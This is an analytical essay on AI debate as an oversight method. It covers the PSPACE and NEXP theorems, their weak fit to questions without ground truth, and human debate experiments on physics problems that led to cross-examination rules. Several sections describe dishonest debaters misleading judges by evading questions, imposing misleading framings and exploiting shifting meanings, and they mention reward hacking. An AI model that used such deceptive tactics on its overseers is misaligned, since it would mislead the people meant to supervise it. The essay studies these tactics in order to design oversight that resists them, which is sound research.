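# What complexity-class results about AI debate can and cannot say about questions with no formal right answer

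## What a complexity class measures, and which questions it leaves out

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that can work out more than the people responsible for them. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training the systems on this game and rewarding each only for winning. They compare it to the board game Go, where a novice cannot judge a professional's move but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. Similarly, a person who could never have found the answer might still be able to tell which debater was right, since each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. This hope rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie,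 which Irving and colleagues leave to experiment.

The same paper proves that if the judge is a fast computer program and the two debaters play perfectly, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that almost certainly includes problems far too hard for the program alone. Other researchers have since proved similar results for other versions of debate and for rival methods of oversight. These theorems concern formal problems of unbounded size, but Irving and colleagues want a hundred-page summary of how well quantitative easing works, or an answer to "Should we interview Eve?", given a résumé. How much we can infer from the theorems about such requests depends on what a complexity class is.

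### Problems as sets of strings

Computational complexity theory sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Its basic object is the decision problem, a yes-or-no question about a family of inputs, such as "Is this number prime?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the standard way to make such a question exact, which is to write every possible input as a string of 0s and 1s and collect the strings for which the answer is yes. This set is called a formal language. An algorithm decides the problem if it correctly reports, for any string, whether that string is in the set. For example, the language of primes written in binary includes 111 (seven) but not 110 (six).

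Under this definition, each string is either in the set or outside it, regardless of anyone's opinion or how long the answer takes to compute. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) regards the output of a machine that halts after 2^(2^10000) steps as no less definite than if it had halted after ten. The definition also assigns difficulty to the infinite set, not to its individual members. Complexity theory therefore defines how hard primality testing is in general, but not how hard it is to tell whether seven is prime.

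Complexity theorists measure an algorithm by counting its steps as a function of the input length, n. Inputs of the same length can differ in difficulty, so theorists use the worst case, the largest number of steps on any input of length n. They then describe how fast that number grows. A function g(n) is of order f(n) if there are a constant c and a size n₀ such that g(n) < c·f(n) for every n from n₀ upwards. The constant lets theorists ignore fixed multiples, and n₀ lets them ignore small inputs. Such statements are called asymptotic because they describe the number of steps as inputs become arbitrarily long. By this standard, 50n^2 and n^2 grow at the same rate, while n^3/1000 grows faster than either, although it is the smallest of the three for every n below 1,000.

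A problem may count as hard in the worst case because of only a few unusual inputs, and programs routinely solve practical instances of problems that look intractable by that standard. The debate theorems are more demanding than claims of hardness because they are claims that a protocol can decide a problem, which means getting every input right, including any that an adversary would pick.

### Four classes and an oracle

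Growth is polynomial if it stays within some fixed power of n, and exponential if it resembles 2^n. Aaronson compares the two to reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length.

P is the class of decision problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether the items in a shopping basket cost more than fifty pounds, since adding up twice as many items takes about twice as long.

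NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. Completing a half-empty Sudoku grid, for example, may take all evening, but anyone can check a finished one in a minute or two.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in n and no limit on time. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a cap on the number of moves. There are exponentially many lines of play, but a program can follow one to its end, note the result, and reuse the same memory for the next.

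NEXP resembles NP on an exponential scale. A "yes" answer has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For example, a tiler might have a few tile designs, rules about which designs may lie side by side, and an order for a square floor whose side is a thirty-digit number of tiles. The order fits on a postcard, but the obvious proof that the tiler can lay the floor is a complete plan showing at least 10^58 tiles.

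Each of the four classes contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than P. Nearly everyone in the field believes that PSPACE is too, but nobody has proved it. So the claim that debate lets a program decide more than it could alone is proved for NEXP but only conjectured for PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues use the classes to describe levels of supervision. They compare P to tasks that a person can do and demonstrate, such as steering a robotic gripper to pick up a block. They compare NP to tasks that a person cannot do but can recognize when done successfully, such as making a robot do a backflip. Debate is for answers with flaws that a person would not notice unaided, where the objections may also have flaws.

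Complexity theory also uses oracles. An oracle is a black box that answers any query of a given kind in a single step, which lets a theorist analyse a procedure that depends on something she cannot describe. For example, a program can find the best of twenty wines by asking an oracle which of two is better, keeping the winner, and comparing it with the next. This takes nineteen queries and requires no definition of good taste. The oracle must give the same answer to the same query every time, and it must never rank one wine above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. A tired wine taster may fail to meet either condition. Some theorists nevertheless model the human judge of a debate as an oracle, and ask whether a theorem relativises, meaning that it still holds when every party can consult the same oracle.

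### Why a class is silent about one fixed size

Suppose one algorithm takes 2^(n/100) steps and another takes n^5. Theorists class the first as infeasible because it is exponential, and the second as feasible because it is polynomial.

| Input length n | 2^(n/100) steps | n^5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10^10 |
| 1,000 | 1,024 | 10^15 |
| 6,300 | 9.2 × 10^18 | 9.9 × 10^18 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 10^20 |

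The curves cross where n equals 500 times the base-2 logarithm of n, at about 6,300. The "infeasible" algorithm is faster for every length from 2 up to that point. At n = 1,000, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish the "infeasible" algorithm in about a microsecond and the other algorithm in eleven and a half days.

Aaronson compares a more extreme pair, 1.00000001^n and n^10000. Theorists equate "polynomial" with "efficient" because the two have coincided so often in practice, and Aaronson thinks the reason they coincide still needs explaining. He notes that critics of his field often complain that an asymptotic statement need not imply anything about the input sizes people care about, and that no finite amount of data could confirm or refute one.

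If the input size is bounded, the classes no longer separate easy problems from hard ones. The answers to any finite list of yes-or-no questions, however hard, can be stored in a table, and a program can look up each answer in at most a constant number of steps. The problem is therefore in P, and so also in NP, PSPACE and NEXP. Ordinary nine-by-nine Sudoku is in P for this reason. Theorists who call Sudoku hard mean a version with grids of every size.

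Aaronson applies the same reasoning to conversation. He supposes that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one concludes that the other is conscious, and he imagines a table that lists every possible conversation up to that length with the next reply. The table would not fit inside the observable universe, but it is finite, so computability theory, which ignores limits on time and memory, cannot rule out a machine that converses like a person. Similarly, if nobody can take in more than, say, a million words of debate on one question, then the debates a judge could read form a finite set, and placing that set in a complexity class is uninformative.

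A table of answers doesn't help someone who does not already have them. Membership in P means that an algorithm exists, whether or not anyone can find it. A commenter on Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), a blog post that ranks oversight methods by the class they reach, gives the example of a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The program runs in constant time, but writing it requires already having the proof.

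A complexity class is therefore informative about a single question only if we extend the question to a family of questions of increasing size n. Aaronson is unsure that this always makes sense, because people can only converse for so long and a test involving human beings may have no version for arbitrary n. Where it does, he thinks it is worth asking whether the resources required grow polynomially or exponentially. For the choice of a holiday, n might be the number of destinations or the length of the guidebook, and the original question doesn't specify which.

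### Questions without ground truth

Ordinary questions differ from formal ones in ground truth as well as size. Ground truth is a right answer that does not depend on the judge's verdict and can be used to score it. A formal language provides one for every string, but an ordinary question can fall short of this in three ways.

A question can have a right answer that nobody can check. A proof several thousand pages long, in mathematics that no living person has mastered, is sound or unsound whatever the judge thinks, so the formal model fits it well even though nobody knows the answer. Debate may help with such questions if the debaters can direct the judge to a specific page and line. It is useless if they have nothing to show, as in Irving and colleagues' example of a tossed coin that nobody ever reveals.

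Vague criteria are a different problem. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues use the example "Where should I go on vacation?", with Alaska and Bali as candidates, and note that a debater might argue that the two are too dissimilar to compare. There is no set of best holidays until someone decides how to weigh warmth against cost or distance. Asking for the cheapest beach above 25 degrees in February would be exact, but that is a new question, and the traveller may not care about the answer. Aaronson points out that if a polynomial-time algorithm could recognise great poetry, then composing it would be a task in NP. The inference is sound, but it faces the same problem because it requires a set of great poems with an exact boundary.

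In other cases the answer depends on values that people have not settled. Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients, one younger and the other longer on the waiting list. The doctors can agree on every medical fact and the meaning of every word and still disagree about who should receive the kidney, because they weigh years of life against fairness differently. Each doctor could draw up an exact set of right decisions, but the sets would differ. Irving and colleagues concede that it is easy to doubt debate on complex moral questions while trusting it to tell a cat from a dog in a photograph the judge cannot see. They ask whether argument will move people away from moral sentiments that are already wrong, which presupposes that some sentiments are wrong. A philosopher who believes in objective moral truths would accept this and say that the kidney question has a right answer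 that cannot be checked. Anyone scoring the judge would still lack an answer key that all the doctors accept.

Real questions often mix the three. Whether to interview Eve depends on how well she would do the job, which nobody will learn if she never gets it. It also depends on what makes a good colleague, which is only loosely defined, and on how much an employer ought to hold a career break against her. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, call a question "fuzzy" when it has no clear criteria and human judgement on it may be systematically wrong.

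Sceptics hold that the analogy between complexity classes and human oversight supports very few conclusions because, as a commenter on Hubinger's post wrote, "Complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits". A person can solve small instances of problems that are hard in general but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though that task is in P. A theorem about polynomial-time judges therefore need not hold for people, especially on questions with no set of right answers. Defenders reply that the theorems are guidance for designers, not predictions, and that they show how a judge with help could outdo a judge without it. Irving and colleagues themselves call their complexity arguments "analogies only". Aaronson defends complexity theory in general on similar grounds, arguing that even an imperfect theory can "clarify the choices" because anyone who rejects its conclusion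 must say which assumption fails.

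## The 2018 theorem that debate reaches PSPACE, applied to a holiday question

To prove their theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H, which can be any program that runs in polynomial time. H reads a question q and what the debaters have said about it, then outputs yes or no. The debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power (an assumption that later researchers dropped) and play perfectly. The questions H can decide then depend on how long the debate may last.

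### One quantifier per statement

If nobody debates, H has to answer q alone, and the problems it can settle are those in P.

Suppose Alice may make one statement, x. The answer to q is yes if some x would make H accept, written ∃x. H(q, x), where ∃ means "there exists". Problems of this form make up NP, and x is the short proof that H checks.

If Bob may reply with a statement y, Alice needs an x that H accepts whatever he says. The formula becomes ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all", and theorists call the class of problems with this form Σ₂P. One such problem is whether a wedding has a seating plan that no group of guests would want to rearrange among themselves. Alice proposes a plan, Bob names a group and a rearrangement, and H checks whether everyone in the group would prefer it.

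Each further statement adds another quantifier, ∃ for Alice and ∀ for Bob. A debate with a fixed number of statements, n, reaches the class ΣₙP. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that each of these classes contains problems missing from the one before. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of q, debate reaches PSPACE. Irving and colleagues state this as Theorem 1: for any problem L in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves L.

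The proof takes two lines because it uses a textbook result. For every L in PSPACE, there are a polynomial-time judge H and a polynomial number n of statements such that a question q belongs to L if and only if ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ⋯ ∃xₙ₋₁. H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁). In a debate judged by H, Alice chooses the ∃ statements and her opponent chooses the ∀ statements, so Alice can force a win exactly when q belongs to L.

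The textbook result relies on repeated halving. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states, so it must either finish within 2^m steps or repeat itself forever. Alice claims that the program ends in "yes" and states what its memory holds halfway through the run. If her claim is false, at least one half of the run contains an error, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice then states what the memory holds at the midpoint of that half, and Bob picks again. After m rounds they disagree about a single step, which H can check, so a run of 2^100 steps needs only 100 rounds.

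### Counting primes up to 64

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many primes lie below a large number. The same debate works with small numbers. There are 18 primes up to 64, 11 of them in the lower half of the range, but Alice claims there are 19. She has to divide her total between the two halves. Bob picks the half he says is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half.

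| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice divides her claim | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 57 |

H checks that each split adds up to the claim, then tests whether 57 is prime. 57 is 3 × 19, so Alice loses. Hiding the extra prime elsewhere would not have helped her. If a total is wrong, at least one of the two counts that add up to it is also wrong, so Bob can always pick a wrong one. If Alice had said 18 and split it correctly, Bob would have had no wrong count to pick.

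The debate takes six halvings because 64 is 2^6. For the primes up to 2^100, a 31-digit number, the debate takes a hundred halvings, and H performs a hundred additions and one primality test. The best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need about 2^50 steps, or a million billion.

Bob has to do the work that H avoids, which here means knowing that there are seven primes between 33 and 64. If he had challenged the lower half instead, where Alice's count of 11 was correct, she could have told the truth from then on and won. If Bob picked halves at random, he would catch this lie one time in 64, and over a hundred halvings he would almost never catch one like it.

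H also accepts that there are 11 primes up to 32 without checking, because Bob did not dispute it. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a blog essay that defends debate on other grounds, calls this strange behaviour to expect from a person. The person would have to assume that at least one debater is honest, and so believe claims about huge computations until someone objected. According to the essay, debate reaches only NP if the person instead weighs each claim on its merits. The essay also questions what the extra rounds are for. They add computing power if the judge is perfect but short of time, whereas a judge who can be fooled may need them to expose a lie in the opening statement.

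### Alaska or Bali

In Irving and colleagues' holiday debate, Alice first proposes Alaska, and Bob counters with Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) repeats the example and adds more possible objections, including jet lag, cost and a business call at an awkward hour. In that version, Alice has no answer to Bob's point about expedited service, and Bali wins.

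Theorem 1 requires a language, an input length, a program H and a limit on the number of statements, and the prime debate has all four. Its language is the set of pairs (N, k) where exactly k primes are less than or equal to N, and its input length is roughly the number of digits in N.

For holidays, the language would be the set of traveller and destination pairs in which the destination is the traveller's best choice, but nobody has defined that set. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) build a general model of debate that takes such a definition as an input, in the form of a function that measures how far each answer is from the truth. For the question "Which restaurant should I go to?", they suggest that the function could measure how dissatisfied one would be at each restaurant. A traveller could do the same for destinations, but she would have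 to decide whether to measure her mood on the flight, on the beach, or a year later.

Irving and colleagues start with a simpler assumption, that the traveller can rank any two destinations. Two statements are then enough. Alice names a destination, Bob names a better one if there is one, and H reports which the traveller prefers. Alice can win only by naming the best destination. This works for ten destinations or ten thousand, so it does not depend on any asymptotic claim. Irving and colleagues use this example to compare debate with amplification, a related method in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones for an AI system to answer. Amplification needs about ten levels of comparisons to find the best of a thousand destinations. But the two-statement debate fails if the traveller's preferences among the best destinations form a cycle, because Bob can then beat any destination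 Alice names.

The ranking also has to stay the same during the debate, but in the example the traveller prefers Bali after the second statement, Alaska after the third and Bali again after the fourth. H therefore has to represent her verdict after she has heard the arguments. She can easily check some statements in Irving and Askell's version, such as "It's January", but not others. When one debater describes the business call as "insignificant compared to trip length", or asserts that there are no larger considerations, H has to output 0 or 1, and only her own reaction determines which.

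We could define the right answer in advance, for example as the trip she would rate highest a month after coming home. The theorem would then apply only if that trip wins under perfect play. Arithmetic guarantees the equivalent for primes, but here we would be guessing how one person responds to argument. Alternatively, we could define her best holiday as whichever one wins under perfect play with her as the judge. The theorem then applies trivially, and if she believes anything she reads in a brochure about Bali, Bali is her best holiday by definition. So we need a stipulation for the "if and only if" in the proof, which connects the outcome of the game to a right answer that existed before it.

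The theorem also requires the number of statements to stay within some polynomial of the input length, whatever we choose to count as that length. This is easy to show in the prime debate because each round halves the range, but a holiday debate has no range to halve. An objection to Bali can be as complicated as the case for Bali, and a reply to the objection can be more complicated still. In one of Kovařík and Carey's constructions, a dishonest debater exploits this by revealing an unlikely problem with an equally unlikely solution, which the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing. The late passport and the expedited service are such a pair. With enough of these pairs, a dishonest debater could stall until the judge ran out of patience.

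### When to stop

In the theorem, the length of the question fixes the number of statements. In the holiday debate, the debaters continue until one of them resigns, believing that no further statement would change the traveller's mind. Irving and colleagues deliberately do not end the debate when she feels sure. After the second statement she might feel sure of Bali because she had forgotten about her passport, and after the third she might feel sure of Alaska because she had never heard of the expedited service. If the debate were limited to three statements, she would go to Alaska. Because the debaters decide when to stop, the result depends on how well they can predict her reactions.

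A debater can also argue that the question is too hard to settle. In a formal game limited to a hundred moves, Alice can claim that a hundred are not enough and then try to avoid losing for that long. Bob proves her wrong if he beats her within the limit; otherwise, she has shown that the outcome depends on longer lines of play. For the holiday, she could claim that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To refute this, Bob would need to name an advantage of Bali that Alice cannot answer with an advantage of Alaska that the traveller considers incomparable. But a traveller who is too easily persuaded that nothing can be known will never get an answer. Irving and colleagues point out that we can notice when Alice says too often that a question is too hard, but may not notice when she should say so and doesn't.

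The formal stopping rule does not carry over, but some tests suggested by the analysis work without an answer key. Irving and colleagues propose asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If her view is still swinging between sides at the end, the debate has failed. Kovařík and Carey construct an example in which a judge is very confident after every round but changes sides each time. They also suggest rerunning the debate with the speakers in the opposite order. If the rewards change a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. Neither test would detect a judge with a settled prejudice, because her verdict would be stable even though it was wrong.

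### Evidence that does not reduce to one point

A debate follows one line of argument, because perfect debaters go straight to the point that matters most. If Alice first answers Alaska and then replies to Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she loses even if Hawaii is better, because by changing her answer she concedes that Bali beats Alaska. But many decisions depend on several considerations that each prove little. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly if the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work in general.

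Kovařík and Carey analyse a case in which debate works. They assume that the pieces of evidence are statistically independent, given the answer, so each multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. If the traveller starts with even odds that she would enjoy Bali, an argument about the weather might multiply them by 4 and one about the flight divide them by 2, leaving 2 to 1 whichever she hears first. Under these conditions, they prove that the debaters have only one optimal answer and that the order of speaking doesn't matter. If the debaters also put their strongest arguments first, the judge can stop early without affecting the result. For example, if the odds on Bali are 4 to 1 and each of the five remaining objections can divide them by at most 1.1, they will end no lower than about 2.5 to 1.

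Holiday arguments are often not independent in this way. If the passport doesn't arrive, the quality of the beaches doesn't matter. Suppose Bali is a good choice only if four conditions hold, the traveller gives each condition even odds, and each debater may reveal three facts. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the honest debater can show that three of the conditions hold while the other talks about something irrelevant. The traveller still gives even odds to a choice that is in fact good. More generally, they prove that a debate's outcome can be as wrong as the scale allows if the answer depends on even one more fact than each debater has turns.

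Kovařík and Carey's debaters may only reveal facts, but under Irving and colleagues' rules, the honest debater could assert that all four conditions hold. The opponent would have to name one that fails, and the traveller would need to check only that one. Kovařík and Carey accept that such broad claims seem critical to the success of debate. In Irving and colleagues' image experiment, too, the honest side did better when the liar had to commit to an answer in advance. The lesson for someone designing a debate, whether or not anyone ever debates a PSPACE problem, is to let debaters make large claims and hold them to what they have said.

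Averages are awkward for debate even though they have exact answers. In his talk slides *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) considers a debate about average human height. If the only checkable facts are individual people's heights, the debaters have to keep halving the world's population, about 33 times for seven billion people. He suggests adding chance to the game. Alice states an average, somebody picks a person at random, and Alice loses points equal to the square of the difference between her average and that person's height. Her best strategy is to state the true mean, and the debate ends in one round. The formal model was useful here because it exposed a weakness that a designer could fix.

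Random events are harder to handle. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating a simulation of two weeks' weather in a place where it rains one day in five. Alice, who wants to put the traveller off, presents a forecast in which it rains every day. Bob cannot point to an implausible day, since rain is always possible, but the chance of fourteen wet days in a row is about one in six billion. Irving and colleagues explain that the theorem still holds if the question specifies all the random numbers in advance, because the simulation then has only one correct outcome. They doubt that real systems could learn to debate this way, especially about something as chaotic as the weather. In some cases Bob could point to a statistic that drifts implausibly, such as total rainfall, but they do not expect to find one every time, and they leave the problem open.

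The theorem also assumes perfect play, which no trained system will achieve. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who come close will miss some arguments but will not try to mislead. They call this hope "far from a solid argument". In his slides, Irving gives an example of how imperfect play could mislead a judge. Alice says there are no black swans, because Bob would have found one if there were. Bob answers that he can't find one but that some may exist. Alice wins the formal game, since a perfect Bob would have produced any black swan that existed. In practice, Bob's failure is good evidence only if he is good at finding swans, and the judge may be unable to tell whether he is. The claim that there are no larger considerations against Bali has the same weakness.

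Irving and colleagues warn that their result may not hold if AI systems need to use powerful but informal reasoning, or if people cannot formalise their criteria for judging. Both conditions are normal for the questions they want debate to answer. Travellers, for example, usually cannot write down exactly what makes one holiday better than another, and if they could, they could use a search engine instead of a debate.

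### Is there a threshold for judges?

Irving and colleagues also draw two hopeful conclusions from the theorem. The first is that, in theory, only the capacity of the AI models and our ability to train them limit debate. They have shown this for formal problems, which answers the objection that a weak judge can never reliably supervise a much stronger system. The second concerns belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They write that the PSPACE argument indicates "some threshold of judge performance" above which only the capacity of the models limits debate in practice. On this view, we still need to find out whether people are above that threshold.

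The theorem gives this second conclusion little support. A threshold requires a range of judges from worse to better and a point where the results change, and Theorem 1 contains no such range. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats judges as limited but free of error. Their computing power is the only thing limited, and they don't need much of it. H only had to add small numbers and test 57, and Irving and colleagues note that the result still holds if the judge can see only a few statements at a time. People fail as judges for other reasons, such as prejudice, fatigue or misunderstanding the question, and the model includes none of these.

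Under the theorem, "we can choose" a judge, H, for any problem in PSPACE, so H may be a different program for each problem, written to suit it. The judge of a holiday question is the traveller, and nobody can program her to suit the question. We can choose among people or train them, and Irving and colleagues suggest majority votes, extra weight for people who prove to be good judges, better instructions and practice. Irving and Askell develop this into a research programme that they hope will find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project who predicted world events better than many professionals. The programme is sensible, but the theorem adds no reason to pursue it.

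By 2019 Irving had become more cautious about the threshold. He and Askell call it "only intuition" and add that the range between clear failure and clear success could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. In his slides, Irving writes that the complexity analogies support the idea "a bit" but that it is "mostly an educated guess", and that he has tried and failed to build a satisfactory mathematical model of it. He also argues from history that people are close to the threshold. Life evolved for about four billion years, and then humans took over the world in about 70,000, perhaps because they had crossed a similar threshold in reasoning. Even if that is right, it concerns only reasoning. The same slides define the threshold in terms of both reasoning ability and morality, and the rise of technology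 is not evidence that people are good judges of moral arguments.

Experiments on questions with known answers suggest that whether debate helps depends on more than the judge's ability. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two AI judges began with almost the same accuracy, but debate raised OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.26% to 78.95%. The second change could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but if both changes are real, a threshold in the judge's unaided accuracy cannot explain them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests AI judges on code and logic problems and finds that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. This suggests that the same judge could benefit from one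 critic but not another, so designers should test the judge and critic together.

Experiments of this kind cannot locate a threshold for the holiday question. A judge is above the threshold if the right answer wins when she presides, so testing her requires a right answer to compare with her verdict. Irving and Askell want to use debate where there is no other source of truth, and they note that nobody can measure whether it worked in those cases. They propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, and testing whether good judges in one field are also good in others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, also calls for experiments with people to find out whether they are above the threshold. Applying results from questions with known answers to contested questions would still be extrapolation.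 *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which describes training systems on mathematical problems, warns that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible reasoning when there is no objective truth to anchor them.

Defining the right answer might make the threshold meaningful even where nobody can measure it. Irving and Askell consider defining it as the answer a person would give if she knew everything, had unlimited time to think, and were protected from her own biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. The definition is attractive for the traveller, since she would presumably want to know about the passport and the jet lag before choosing. But Irving and Askell doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, and they expect that different people would still disagree after reaching it. Each judge would then have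 a separate right answer, and perhaps a separate threshold.

Irving and Askell also suggest a way to test judges when only part of the truth is known. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, using names that sounded either white or African American. Otherwise identical résumés received different numbers of replies. Irving and Askell propose adding a few rounds of debate to a task like this and seeing whether the gap narrows. The experimenters don't need to know whether an employer should interview any particular applicant, because most people agree that the answer should not depend on the name. A wider gap would show that debate had made the judges worse. If the gap closed, the judges would have overcome one bias, but they might still have picked the wrong people.

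## Debates on physics problems and the NEXP result for cross-examination

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI researchers Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving tested debate with people playing the part of the AI systems. In *Writeup*, they compare supervising an AI system to hiring a physicist. If a layperson pays her according to how good her answers look, she has a reason to give lazy and incorrect ones. Rules that give human experts a reason to be honest might do the same for AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

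Each debate had two people who understood a physics problem and a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks how the water level changes when a floating ice cube melts, if the cube has a big pocket of air inside. (The level stays the same, because the ice melts into the volume of water it was displacing.)

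The 90% target replaced a more conventional plan. At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They would compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, right or wrong. The workers rushed, but the debates were also unreliable when the judges were clever and motivated, could question the debaters, and spent about an hour on the task. The team concluded that honest debaters needed a clear, systematic advantage, which is also quicker to measure than a small improvement over a baseline. After that, they mostly ran debates among themselves, diagnosed each failure, changed the rules and tried again. In an interview with Filan (2021) on his AI alignment podcast,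 Barnes says that "experiments" is "a slightly strong word" for this.

### How the wrong answers won

Dishonest debaters often won by evading questions. In one free-text debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. Her opponent pretended not to know what "density varying" meant and asked a question of his own. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered, and both sides ended up repeating their most compelling points.

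A dishonest debater could also control the framing by breaking the problem down wrongly and then making claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. The honest debater did worse when she spent the debate attacking his framework than when she presented her own case. The team therefore had both debaters write at the same time and required each to make a case and attack the other's.

To stop the evasion, the researchers made the debaters choose one disputed claim and spend the next round on it alone. The judge's verdict on the last and narrowest claim then decided the whole debate, much as a single step decides the formal game. But this exposed another problem, because a debater had only 250 characters, about 40 words, for a claim and its support, and the meaning of such short statements could shift when the opponent challenged them.

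In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means the ice that remains, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't spill, because the ice only takes up room the air used to occupy. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. No single meaning makes both steps true, but whichever step the honest debater challenged, her opponent chose the meaning that made that step true. Explaining this to the judge did not work reliably within the character limit.

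Barnes doubts that a more attentive judge would solve such problems. When two physicists accuse each other of a mistake, a judge who does not understand the subject cannot tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters do know, so the rules have to use their knowledge.

### Why a program cannot fall for this

None of these tricks would work on H, the program that judges debates in the PSPACE theorem. H accepts or rejects every possible string of symbols, so it can reject Alice's reply if she gives a question where the rules require a number. Bob challenges Alice by picking the first half or the second, so she cannot pretend to misunderstand him. She also cannot impose a misleading framework, because the rules fix in advance how the problem divides.

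Her statements also keep the same meaning throughout the debate. When she reports the contents of a program's memory halfway through a run, the same string of bits ends the first half and begins the second. In the debate about primes up to 64, the number 32 belongs to the lower half of the range whichever half Bob challenges. Barnes and colleagues give a version in English where the meaning changes. A debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. She counts three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two "between 5 and 10", which is correct only if 5 is counted again.

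The PSPACE theorem therefore did not predict the most damaging failures. But ambiguity appears in the formal model if the memory is too large to write down. Suppose a program runs for 2^n steps and its memory holds more than the judge can read in the whole debate. Alice can then give only a short description of the memory at the halfway point. In the first round, Bob can still challenge her, because exactly one halfway state follows from the start and exactly one leads to the end she claims, so he can ask about a bit where the two differ. In later rounds, Alice may have given only vague descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch. Exponentially many states may fit her description of the middle, some consistent with the first half and others with the second, but none with both. Bob then cannot find out which half is wrong with any polynomial number of questions.

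Barnes and colleagues treat the iceberg as a practical case of the same limit. In both cases, a short phrase stands for something that would take too long to specify, and the dishonest debater benefits from leaving it unspecified.

### The rules of cross-examination

To fix this, they let a debater question earlier copies of her opponent. In an ordinary round, each debater writes two to four supporting claims and then objects to the other's claims, with 250 characters for each task. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The team let the dishonest debater choose which one, to test the rules under bad conditions.

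Instead of making an argument, a debater may cross-examine her opponent by asking a question about any of his earlier claims, objections or answers. A copy of the opponent, as he was just after writing that passage, replies. The question and the reply are each limited to 200 characters. The copy has no access to anything that happened later, so it cannot adjust its answer to suit the claim now under attack. A statement therefore means whatever its author would have said it meant at the time.

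Each question goes to a fresh copy of the opponent, and the copies cannot communicate. The questioner may ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. An opponent who makes up answers therefore risks self-contradiction, but an honest opponent with a settled meaning loses nothing. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes, so clarification no longer uses up the judge's ten minutes.

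In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether the displacement includes the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, she attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If he includes the air, she attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes instead of sinking. If he refuses to answer, she rephrases the question and eventually shows the judge that he is evading it. Similarly, a copy who has to define "between 5 and 10" must either leave out 5, so that 7 is the only prime, or include it and count it twice.

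Nobody can copy a person, so the human debates could only approximate these rules. In one version, a debater who was surprised by an answer could go back to the relevant passage. Her opponent then settled on an answer, and they replayed the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could go back again and again. In another version, which the team had not tested, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. When a debater challenges an answer, her opponent's partner reads the debate up to the disputed passage and answers the same question. The challenger's team wins the debate if her partner can tell which of the two answers came from the opponent's partner. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with a less than even chance of winning should issue a challenge.

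### Committing to 10^58 tiles

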